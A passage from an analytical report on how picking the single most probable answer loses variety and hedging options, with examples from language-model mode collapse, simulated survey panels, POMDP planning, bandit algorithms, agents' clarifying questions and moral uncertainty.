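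Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes to how people use a model can't fix collapse on their own. Their main evidence comes from testing only one such change: when they stopped Think from reasoning first, its answers didn't become more varied. Zhang and colleagues report that their prompts recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests why this might be possible. It found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. At least some of the collapse seems to affect what a model writes by default more than what it can produce or recognise.

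### When one answer is what people want

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and Think in 93%, although both usually found the right answer at least once in 16 tries. Someone who asks for a medicine's dose or the result of a sum wants the same correct answer each time, and so does a company that needs to test its software before customers use it.

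Less variety can come with better quality, even in creative writing. The diversity of Think's and Instruct's stories fell by 63%, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A person who asks for one story gets a better one but doesn't see how similar it is to other people's.

A single answer can also be the best choice when tastes differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the model has no information about which a given user prefers. Always answering A pleases 60 people in 100, while sampling A and B in those proportions pleases 52. Xiao and colleagues' correction would satisfy fewer people than the collapse it is meant to prevent, as long as each person receives one answer and only their own satisfaction counts. Matching the split in preferences is better if the answers are supposed to represent the population, or if thousands of people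 will publish what they receive.

Collapse is also harmful when a developer needs many different attempts from the same model. *PRISM* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning depends on trying alternatives, and that a model has little new to learn from if it keeps producing versions of one solution. For example, 16 sampled answers from Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models on the school mathematics problems contained about as much variety of meaning as 1.3 completely different answers.

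## Simulated survey respondents

A lack of variety does the most damage when the answers are meant to represent a population, as in a simulated poll. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) describes the usual method, in which a language model answers survey questions as each of many people described in short profiles. Researchers call the results a "silicon sample". Jang and colleagues also used this method.

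In the simplest version, the model picks one answer for each profile and the researcher counts the picks. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) gives the formula for the share of $N$ profiles that choose option $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{x}_j = x\},$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the pick for profile $j$, and the term in the sum is 1 if that pick is $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is "classify and count" applied to imaginary people. The alternative is its probabilistic version, in which the model gives every option a probability and the researcher averages these across profiles.

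### How 30% becomes zero

Suppose a town wants to know which of three services its 1,000 residents think needs money most. A model knows only whether each resident is younger or older, and it assigns accurate probabilities to each group's answers.

| | Housing | Transport | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 younger residents | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 400 older residents | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Average of the probabilities | 38% | 30% | 32% |
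| Count of the most probable answers | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Transport has a 30% chance of being chosen in every profile, but another service is always more likely, so nobody chooses transport in the simulated poll. The poll also exaggerates the difference between the age groups in support for housing, which is 30 percentage points in reality and 100 in the simulation. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found both kinds of error in practice. Simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

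Sampling from accurate probabilities would bring transport back to about 30%, but Jang and colleagues' tests suggest that chat models often can't sample that way.

### Options that nobody ticks

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested both methods on six questions from surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany that let people choose several options. Three to five models answered each question for up to 500 profiles, each with only four demographic details. For each profile, a model first listed the options that applied, then gave every option a probability in a separate request. The questions had 60 options in total, giving 206 option-model pairs.

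In 85 of the 206 combinations, no simulated respondent ticked the option, and in another 15 every one did. No option had an average probability of zero. Part of this difference is expected, because an average is zero only if every probability in it is zero, but some of the options that no simulated respondent ticked were common among real respondents. In the American survey, 22.1% of people reported visiting an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no respondents who did. In the German survey, 23% named immigration as an important issue, but two of the three models produced no respondents who did.

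When people can tick as many options as they like, each option is a separate yes-or-no choice, so the earlier problem with a 50% cut-off applies. An option whose probability is below 50% for every simulated respondent is never picked, and one that is above 50% for all of them is always picked. This probably explains much of the pattern in Doudkin's results, where direct picks pushed options of middling popularity towards zero and inflated the most salient ones. The errors from probabilities were more even across rare and middling options, although the estimates for the rarest were slightly too high.

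"Middling popularity" refers to how many people choose an option, not its position on a scale. Emergency room visits and immigration aren't on a scale. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the middle answer may be the most popular, and counting top picks would then inflate its share.

On the question about life events, asking for probabilities reduced the average error per option from 8.8–11.8 percentage points to 2.1–5.3, depending on the model. Across all six questions, the error fell by 17.0 points for the most popular third of options and by about 2 points for the middle third, but rose by 4.3 points for the rarest third. Dropping an option that 3% of people choose produces an error of only 3 points, so a probability that is somewhat too high can easily produce a larger one.

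Those averages seem to include one avoidable error. The German question allowed at most two choices, so the probabilities for each profile should add up to no more than 200%. The totals averaged 620% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 760% for GPT-4o mini, and the resulting estimates were much worse than those from direct picks. Scaling each profile's probabilities down to the 200% limit cut the average error from 26.8 points to 3.5 for Claude and from 35.5 to 5.2 for GPT-4o mini.

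More randomness didn't help the direct picks. On the life events question, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 changed their average error by less than half a point in the three models that allowed it. (Doudkin declares a commercial interest in simulated panels, but the results count against the way companies usually validate them.)

### Answers that narrow towards the average

The same counting method can instead remove the extremes when forecasts cluster inside a wide middle band. If every profile gives "the economy will stay the same" a probability of 50% and splits the rest between "better" and "worse", the simulated poll shows nobody expecting a change, although half of the population does.

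*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of narrowing using a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The researchers gave language models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers, and had the models predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on the answers of about 960 other respondents. They measured spread as the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

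| | Exactly right | Spread (real answers = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 46.6% | 0 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

Every method produced a narrower spread than the real answers, so the narrowing isn't peculiar to language models. A standard identity shows why best guesses tend to have this effect. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is what the predictor knows about them, then

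$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)].$$

The last term is the disagreement among people with the same profile. A method that predicts the group's average answer for each of them loses that term. If the profile explains half of the variance in answers, the standard deviation of the predictions is only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ times that of the real answers, even if the method makes no avoidable mistakes. Picking the most probable answer doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also gives everyone with the same profile the same answer.

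The spread of answers narrowed most on a five-point question about whether it would be good to have a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections. The language models' answers had between 0.32 and 0.46 of the real spread, and the random forest's had 0.20, meaning it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Two of the three language models kept more spread than the random forest but got fewer answers right. Ku and colleagues suggest that such models may be preferable when the variety of a population matters more than accuracy about individuals. That is possible, but scattered mistakes also add spread. Shuffling the real answers among the respondents, for example, would preserve the spread exactly, even though the answers would no longer be matched to the people who gave them. On a scale from 0 for Taiwanese independence to 10 for unification with China, the same two models gave more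 varied answers than real people did. The three language models averaged 23% exactly right on that question, while the random forest got 56% right with only 0.69 of the real spread.

### One answer or a set of probabilities

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on the US General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The ranges cover four models, except in the last cell, which omits Llama-3.1-8B because most of its responses were invalid.

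| | Single answers | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| US attitudes | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| Values in 63 countries | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage for stated probabilities over single picks in a larger experiment, with 32 million simulated responses from ten open models. The researchers compared eight ways of getting answers from the models, checking the results against real answers within subgroups, such as women or the residents of one state. For votes, they measured error by the total variation distance, as Jang and colleagues did. After adjusting for the model and the format of the options, the error was lower for stated probabilities than for single picks by 0.073 for the 2016 US election, 0.054 for the 2017 German election and 0.009 for the 2025 German election. Stated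 probabilities also did better on an attitude scale, where the error measure accounts for how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones.

Using the model's top pick predicted individual people's answers slightly better on all four surveys. The advantage was at most 0.03 in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines missed cases and false alarms, and here gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Researchers therefore have a reason to use the top pick when filling in one person's missing answer, but a stronger reason to avoid it when estimating what share of a group would give each answer.

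The error also depends on how the researcher obtains the probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues' most common alternative was to read the model's internal probabilities for the first word of its answer. On the two German elections, this method's error was 0.22 and 0.30 higher than when the model wrote out the probabilities in its reply. Post-training probably contributes to this difference by changing the internal probabilities.

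### What a simulation is worth in real people

An error of 0.02 on one of these measures doesn't tell a pollster how many interviews a simulation could save. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert error into a number of respondents. If a share $\theta_k$ of the population would choose option $k$, a random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $V/n$, where

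$$V = \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k).$$

A simulation with squared error $G$ is as accurate as a poll of $r = V/G$ real respondents, where $G$ and $V$ are averages over many questions. If opinion splits 60/40, $V$ is 0.48. A simulation that typically reports 70/30 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is as accurate as a poll of 24 people. In the town example, $V$ is 0.663 and counting the most probable answers gives a squared error of 0.145. The poll of 1,000 imaginary residents is therefore about as accurate as a poll of five real ones, even though the model's probabilities were perfect.

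Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as a sample of 6 to 23 real respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49, partly because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate. On the older surveys, giving every option an equal share was as accurate as a sample of 4 respondents, and copying another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10.

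These figures are for a whole simulation, so running more profiles through the same model doesn't multiply them. The models estimated the shares directly, except for the three smallest, whose shares came from internal probabilities. None of the figures came from counting single picks, which would probably have been worth less. In Doudkin's three questions with properly matched populations, asking a model directly for the population's shares gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for counting picks. Averaging probabilities across profiles, with scaling where necessary, gave a slightly lower error of 5.3 points.

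Using several models adds little, because they make similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, against 23 for the best one, Claude Fable 5.2. By contrast, 100 real interviews combined with a simulation worth 23 respondents give an estimate worth 123, if weighted correctly. But these figures are averages. The worst tenth of questions produced half of the best model's squared error, so a model that does well on average can still be far off on a single question.

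### What probabilities can't repair

Asking for probabilities keeps minority answers in the total, but it can't correct a model's errors about groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to 67% in Chen and colleagues' simulations. For both Claude models tested, the typical exaggeration on the US questions was slightly larger with stated probabilities than with single answers.

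Models also have trouble combining group memberships. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, examined profiles with two characteristics, such as Black Republicans. They compared a model's errors for the combined group with its errors for each separate group and with the sum of the two. For GPT-4o mini, the errors for a single group were the better match in 78% of cases. They calculated that this figure would be about 40% if a model combined the two characteristics properly and about 84% if it ignored one. The result hardly changed whether they asked for a distribution, sampled one person at a time or read the model's internal probabilities.

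Separate probabilities for each question also don't show how the answers are related. Suppose half of the people with a certain profile like both their job and their manager, and the other half like neither. A model that gives each question a 50% chance of "yes" gets both totals right. But if a researcher draws the two answers independently, about half of the simulated people will like one and not the other, though no real person in the group does.

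In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) observed this loss with 14 models that return only probabilities, using a 68-question survey of Lithuanian employees. Drawing answers at random matched the real spread of answers to each question much more closely than rounding each mean to the nearest answer. But it weakened the match with the real pattern of correlations between questions for every model, by more than half for seven of them.

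All 14 models' probabilities predicted individual people's answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. The profiles contained little predictive information, since a statistical model trained on real employees' profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Much richer profiles haven't solved the problem. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models were given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, but their answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with that person's own.

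## Actions that are best in no single state

Adding up probabilities can recover an answer that a simulated survey has lost, but it can't recover a hedging action, which has no probability to add up. Actions that gather information, such as asking a question or reading a map, are just as easy to miss. They aren't the best action in any particular state, because an agent that already knew the state would have no use for them.

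### A drug that is never the best one

The standard example in philosophy comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). In Fred Feldman's retelling, Dr Jill has to choose one of three drugs for her patient John. Drug A is certain to relieve most of his illness. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

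Suppose, purely for illustration, that partial relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and death −100, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure:

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Drug B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

Jill is certain that drug A isn't the best one for John, but she should still prescribe it. B and C are each 50% likely to be the best, so a doctor who picked the drug most likely to be best would risk John's life.

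A can be the better choice even when B is very likely to be the cure. If B is the cure with probability $p$, its expected value is $10p - 100(1-p)$, which exceeds A's value of 8 only if $p$ is above 108/110, or about 98.2%. The threshold is this high because prescribing A instead of B gives up 2 points if B is the cure and saves 108 if it isn't. If the wrong drug did little harm, so that it was still worth more than 6, B and C would both be better than A at even odds.

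The example is a problem for the view that the right act is whichever one will in fact have the best result, since on that view prescribing A is certainly wrong. Jackson instead judges acts by their expected value. Feldman argues that moving to expected utility doesn't answer a different complaint about utilitarianism, that people can't follow it because they can't know which act will turn out best. The calculation is easy here only because the example supplies the probabilities and values.

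A test that identified the cure would let Jill get 10 points instead of 8, so it would be worth up to 2. If her only options were B and C, the same test would be worth up to 55. A good hedge therefore makes information less valuable, and an agent without one may need to find out more before acting.

### Listening before opening a door

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

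At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

The agent now has a clear favourite, but acting on it is still a bad bet. If a second sound also comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tiger is on the left as

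$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and the expected value of opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7.

If the two sounds disagree, they cancel out and the agent is back where it started. Two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, so an agent that waits until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other listens 2.7 times on average. The next table compares this policy with three others, counting each act of listening or opening a door as one step:

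| When the agent opens a door | Chance of the right door | Average times listening | Value per door opened | Value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| After one sound | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| After a lead of two sounds | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 | **+1.08** |
| After a lead of three sounds | 99.5% | 4.2 | **+5.2** | +0.98 |

For a single pair of doors, a lead of three is best. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the agent faces a new pair each time it opens a door and values early rewards more than late ones, so speed matters too. They found that it should wait for a lead of two. When they reduced its hearing accuracy to 65%, it needed a lead of five, which brings the probability to about 0.96.

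### Planning for the most likely state

The best plan is easy to work out with two doors, but doing so quickly becomes impractical in larger problems. The tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state directly. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* (Murphy, 2000) reports that computers at that time could find exact solutions only for POMDPs with a few dozen states. Researchers have therefore used several shortcuts.

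The simplest is the *most-likely-state rule*. The agent works out the best action for each state as if it could see which state it was in, and then takes the action for whichever state is most probable. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, writes this as

$$\pi_{\text{MLS}}(b) = \pi_{\text{MDP}}\big(\arg\max_s\, b(s)\big),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, and $\pi_{\text{MDP}}(s)$ is the best action in that state. This is the argmax decision applied to states.

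An agent that follows the rule never listens for the tiger, because listening isn't the best action in either state. At even odds, it breaks the tie and opens a door, with an expected value of −45. If it heard one sound for free, it would still open a door, with an expected value of −6.5. MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), a set of lecture slides, calls the rule a bad approximation because it treats near-certain and very uncertain beliefs alike.

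Robots have nevertheless succeeded by acting on the most probable state. The winner of a 1994 office-delivery contest kept a list of its possible locations, planned a route from the most likely one, and replanned when the most likely location was no longer on the route. It was often wrong by a doorway or two, but it almost always identified the right corridor, so its mistakes were usually small and it could correct them as it moved. *Acting Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) compared several shortcuts for choosing a robot's actions, in simulation and on a real robot, because finding the best policy was generally impractical.

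Acting on the most probable state is more dangerous when a mistake has serious consequences or cannot be undone. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* warns that robt control programs often treat the most likely position as the true one, which can cause serious errors when the robot is very uncertain. A robot that is almost equally likely to be on the fourth or the seventh floor would do better to look for a sign than to act as if it were on the more likely floor.

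In one important class of problems, planning for the most likely state is exactly right. MIT notes that the rule is optimal for linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems, in which the state changes linearly, the noise is normally distributed and the cost grows with the square of the error. For example, suppose that an object is at an unknown position $x$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a controller can shift it by $a$ to bring it as close to zero as possible. The expected cost is

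$$E[(x+a)^2] = (\mu + a)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The best shift is $-\mu$, and for a normal distribution the mean is also the mode. Greater uncertainty about the position makes the result worse but doesn't change the best shift. The tiger problem is different because the two doors require opposite actions and there is no door halfway between them.

### When a rule assumes that the doubt will disappear

A better shortcut, called QMDP, uses the whole set of probabilities. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting with full knowledge of the state from the next step onwards. QMDP takes the action with the highest average:

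$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a).$$

This method selects actions by expected utility but falsely assumes that the agent will know the true state after its next action. It can choose a hedging action. In Jackson's example it selects drug A, because the values 8, −45 and −45 don't depend on later events.

QMDP can gather information, since it listens for the tiger. Murphy goes too far in saying that shortcuts of this kind never do, and so does Spaan, who says the same of QMDP. With a single pair of doors, listening has a reward of −1 and the agent then expects to know which door to open, so QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9. Opening a door is worth more than 9 only if the agent is at least 99.1% sure of the tiger's position, so it listens until it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, which is also the best policy.

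However, QMDP picks listening for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent can also wait silently, for a reward of −0.5. Waiting reveals nothing, but QMDP values it at −0.5 + 10 = 9.5 because it assumes that the agent will know the tiger's position on the next step whatever it does. The agent would therefore wait forever, losing 0.5 at each step.

In a problem from MIT's slides, a robot approaches a T-junction with a reward of 100 on one side and a loss of 100 on the other. A map at the far end of another passage shows which side has the reward. Choosing a side at random has an expected value of zero. QMDP gives the robot no reason to fetch the map, because it assumes the robot is about to learn the answer without it.

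The method can still work very well. Murphy reports that GIB, which he describes as the best bridge program in the world, used a very similar one. GIB dealt the hidden cards at random in ways that fitted the play so far, worked out the best play for each deal as if all the cards were visible, and combined the results. A program like this can find a card that does acceptably across many deals, but it doesn't rate a card higher for helping to locate the missing queen.

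Murphy also describes a partial remedy called dual-mode control, in which the agent uses one of these shortcuts when it is fairly sure of the state and otherwise acts to reduce its uncertainty. This would make the robot fetch the map and the agent listen for the tiger, but the designer has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. The right limit depends on how bad the mistakes would be, as the right confidence threshold did for factual questions.

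### Why sampling doesn't bring these actions back

Sampling restores missing outcomes to a list of predictions, but it doesn't always restore missing actions. A method called *Thompson sampling* picks each action with the probability that this action is the best one. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which this method never picks the action that would help most.

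An agent chooses repeatedly among actions numbered from 0 to $K$. One of actions 1 to $K$, each equally likely, is the winner and pays 1 every time, while the rest of them pay nothing. Action 0 pays $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winner. This is never more than one half, but the agent can identify the winner from a single payment. For instance, a payment of 0.125 means that the winner is action 4.

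Action 0 has no chance of being the best, so Thompson sampling never picks it and tries the other actions one at a time. With 100 of them, the agent makes an average of 49.5 wrong choices before it finds the best one. An agent that started with action 0 would identify the best action after one step, and would earn about 0.97 less reward than if it had picked that action immediately.

Expected-utility selection would choose action 0 even if the agent ignored the information it would gain. With 100 possible winners, action 0 has an expected reward of about 0.026 on the first step, compared with 0.01 for each of the other actions. Thompson sampling doesn't choose it because the method selects actions only by their probability of being the best, regardless of their reward when they aren't.

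A doctor using Thompson sampling in Jackson's example would prescribe B and C half the time each, with an expected value of −45, and would never prescribe A. An agent using it in the tiger problem would open a door at random.

Sampling does help when the neglected action might be the best one. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a familiar action succeeds half the time, and an unfamiliar one succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Suppose the unfamiliar action has a 20% chance of being the better one. Its overall chance of success is then 35%, so an agent that maximized its expected reward in the next round would always choose the familiar action and never learn whether the other was better. Thompson sampling tries the unfamiliar action in a fifth of the early rounds and eventually learns which is better.

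Russo and Van Roy propose *information-directed sampling*, which weighs the expected loss from an action against what the agent would learn from it. If $\Delta$ is the expected shortfall compared with the best action, and $g$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best, the method makes

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{g}$$

as small as possible. (It may randomize between two actions to do so.) With 100 possible winners and uncertainty measured in bits, this ratio is about 0.14 for action 0 and 12 for each of the others, so the method starts with action 0.

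In their example of a more familiar kind of compromise, a shop recommends several products at a time to a customer whose type it doesn't know. If it knew the type, it would recommend only products of that type, so Thompson sampling always offers products of a single type. A mixed set is not the best offer for any one type, but the customer's choice and review reveal much more about which type they are. If there are 100 types, and customers reliably choose and praise a product of their own type when they see one, offering five types at a time identifies the customer's type within 20 rounds. Offering one type at a time could take about 100.

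The measure covers only uncertainty about which action is best, because some information has no bearing on the decision. If the shop can display everything it sells, the customer will find her favourite and the shop doesn't need to learn anything more. Under a rule that rewarded all learning, the shop might then hide that favourite to find out what she likes second best.

### When an agent should ask a question

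Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, face this kind of choice whenever a request is unclear. Suppose an assistant has to email a contract to "Smith", and its user has two contacts with that name. If the assistant knew which Smith the user meant, asking would only cause a delay, so asking isn't the best action under either reading. Suppose that the assistant's favoured reading is right with probability $p$, that success is worth $r$ and a mistake is worth $w$, and that asking costs $c$ and settles the matter. Asking is then better when

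$$r - c > p\,r + (1-p)\,w, \quad \text{or} \quad (1-p)(r-w) > c.$$

The assistant should ask the user when the chance of a mistake times the points a mistake would lose is greater than the points lost by asking. Suppose success is worth 10 points, asking loses 1, and the assistant is 90% sure of the recipient. If sending the contract to the wrong person is worth −50, a mistake is 60 points worse than success, so asking saves an expected 6 points and is worthwhile. If the email is only a draft that the user will check anyway, a mistake might be worth 8. Asking would then save only 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should go ahead.

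This assumes that the question is good and that the agent uses the reply. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, points out that a useful question must be both relevant to success and answerable by the user. Someone who reports a bug can usually say what they saw on the screen, but may not know which part of the code caused it.

### What agents do with unclear requests

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that agents ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, especially later in a conversation. It also cites Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up a missing detail instead of asking for it. An agent that fills in the most likely date for a flight, for example, makes an argmax decision about what its user wants.

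*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested more recent models on computer tasks with simulated users who sometimes left out a requirement. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%.

Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Even when the agent asked about a missing requirement on an information task, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. Agents met the same requirements 61% of the time when the original request included them.

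In the email example, if, as in these figures, about a quarter of questions address the missing fact and three in ten of those lead to the right action, the expected saving falls from 6 points to about 0.4. That is less than the points lost by asking, so agents that ask poor questions may be right to ask few. This fits the results of *PersonaCUABench*, which compared runs of the same task with and without a question. Scores were higher with a question for four models and lower for five.

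The simulated users were partly responsible for the low scores. They contradicted the task in 9% of their answers, and runs with such an answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the rest. Real users also change their minds and misremember, but these results don't measure how often.

Whether agents checked before acting depended heavily on the user's instructions. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked the user a question, mostly for confirmation, in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Following such an instruction is sensible, but it leaves the user to judge in advance which actions are risky.

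*AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents would succeed more often if they asked better questions. It estimated that receiving the information they requested would raise their success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.1 points when the context was unclear. These estimates do not come from agents that actually received answers. When the context was unclear, asking could also reduce the amount of text an agent had to process by an estimated 7,700 tokens.

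The same study compared several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work. Agents requested information at an average rate of 26.6% in the NullClaw harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the others. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on the harness's design, as well as on the model's uncertainty.

Agents can also ask too much. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. An AI judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any questions, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of such runs. Across all the models, the share with too little clarification was 26% overall and 48% among failed tasks. This is consistent with poor questioning causing failures, although a difficult task could also cause both. The agents did worse than with complete instructions, even though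 the simulated user was willing to supply all the missing information.

A more direct approach builds the comparison into the agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes an agent that asks only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its use of tools. The second condition matters, as in the shop example, because an agent could reduce its uncertainty by asking about things that don't affect the task.

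### Asking a model to work out expected utility

An early attempt to have language models compare actions systematically was *DeLLMa* (2024). A user supplies a goal, a list of possible actions and some background, and the method then has four steps:

1. The model lists the unknown facts that could affect the goal and the values each might take.
2. It gives a probability to each possibility.
3. It gives a value to each action in each possible state, based on the user's goal.
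4. The method calculates each action's expected utility and returns the action with the highest.

Separating the steps makes a hedging action visible. With Jackson's three drugs and the values used earlier, the fourth step would return drug A even if the model's probabilities were quite inaccurate, since A is the best choice unless B or C is more than 98.2% likely to be the cure. Separating the steps also avoids relying on the model to apply the payoffs implicitly. Current models do this badly. Kalai and colleagues found that models still answered too often when they were told the penalty for wrong answers.

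The procedure chooses only from the user's list, so it can't find a compromise that isn't on it. If a doctor listed only B and C, the recommendation would be dreadful however careful the calculation. The procedure also gives each action a single value in each state, but the value of asking a question depends on what the agent does with the answer.

The tiger problem illustrates the second limitation. If listening simply has a value of −1 in both states, it beats opening a door at −45, and again at −6.5 after one sound, so the calculation happens to give good advice. Now suppose that the tiger only scratches, and the wrong door costs 10 instead of 100. At even odds, opening a door has an expected value of 0, and listening still has a value of −1. The calculation recommends opening a door. But listening once and then opening the likelier door is worth

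$$-1 + 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 10 = 6.$$

Expected-utility selection reliably finds an informative action, such as listening, only if it compares plans that specify what to do after each possible answer. A user would therefore have to list "listen, then open the door on the quieter side" as a complete plan.

### Following one's favourite moral theory

All of these calculations put the possible results on a single scale. People who are unsure which moral theory is true may not have such a scale. Philosophers call one simple response *My Favourite Theory*, which is to act on the theory one finds most credible. It applies the most-likely-state rule to ethics and excludes compromise in the same way.

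The first example of a hedge in this report also works with two moral theories in place of its two states. Suppose theory 1 has a probability of 0.6 and theory 2 has a probability of 0.4. Option X is worth 10 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, option Y is worth 0 under theory 1 and 10 under theory 2, and a compromise is worth 7 under both. Someone who follows only the more probable theory chooses X, although the compromise has a higher expected value (7 compared with 6).

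Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule on the ground that values can't be compared across theories. The point is a serious one, because the calculation assumed that a unit of value in theory 1 is worth the same as a unit in theory 2. The next table shows what happens if it isn't:

| Worth of one unit in theory 2, in units of theory 1 | X | Y | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **6** | 0.4 | 4.5 |
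| 1 | 6 | 4 | **7** |
| 10 | 6 | **40** | 32.2 |

Each of the three options is best at one of these exchange rates. If nothing determines the true rate, the expected values don't show that the compromise is better. This problem doesn't arise in Jill's case, because the same illness and the same patient were at stake whichever drug was the cure.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reply that people should maximize expected choice-worthiness whenever they can. An option's choice-worthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. They accept that some comparisons may be impossible, but argue that people shouldn't ignore their second-favourite theory when a comparison is available. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that precise comparisons are often possible between theories that share enough principles.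 For instance, two theories might agree about how much human suffering matters and differ only about animals. On this view, the difficulty of comparing very different theories isn't a general objection to hedging.

My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories, just as the most likely football result depended on how we grouped the scores. If theory 1 has a probability of 0.6 and theory 2 has 0.4, theory 1 is the favourite. But if we count theory 1 as two versions with a probability of 0.3 each, theory 2 becomes the favourite, although the person's moral views haven't changed.

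In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson later turned against the rule with an argument that doesn't require comparing values across theories. He shows that the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose, for example, that someone favours theory 1 and accepts an offer that gains 1 point by its standards and loses 10 by those of theory 2. A new argument then persuades them to favour theory 2, and they accept an offer that gains 1 point by its standards and loses 10 by those of theory 1. By each theory's standards, they have lost 9 points in total and would have done better to refuse both offers. Gustafsson finds the same problem in several other methods that avoid comparing values across theories.

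## What the cases share and which remedy fits each

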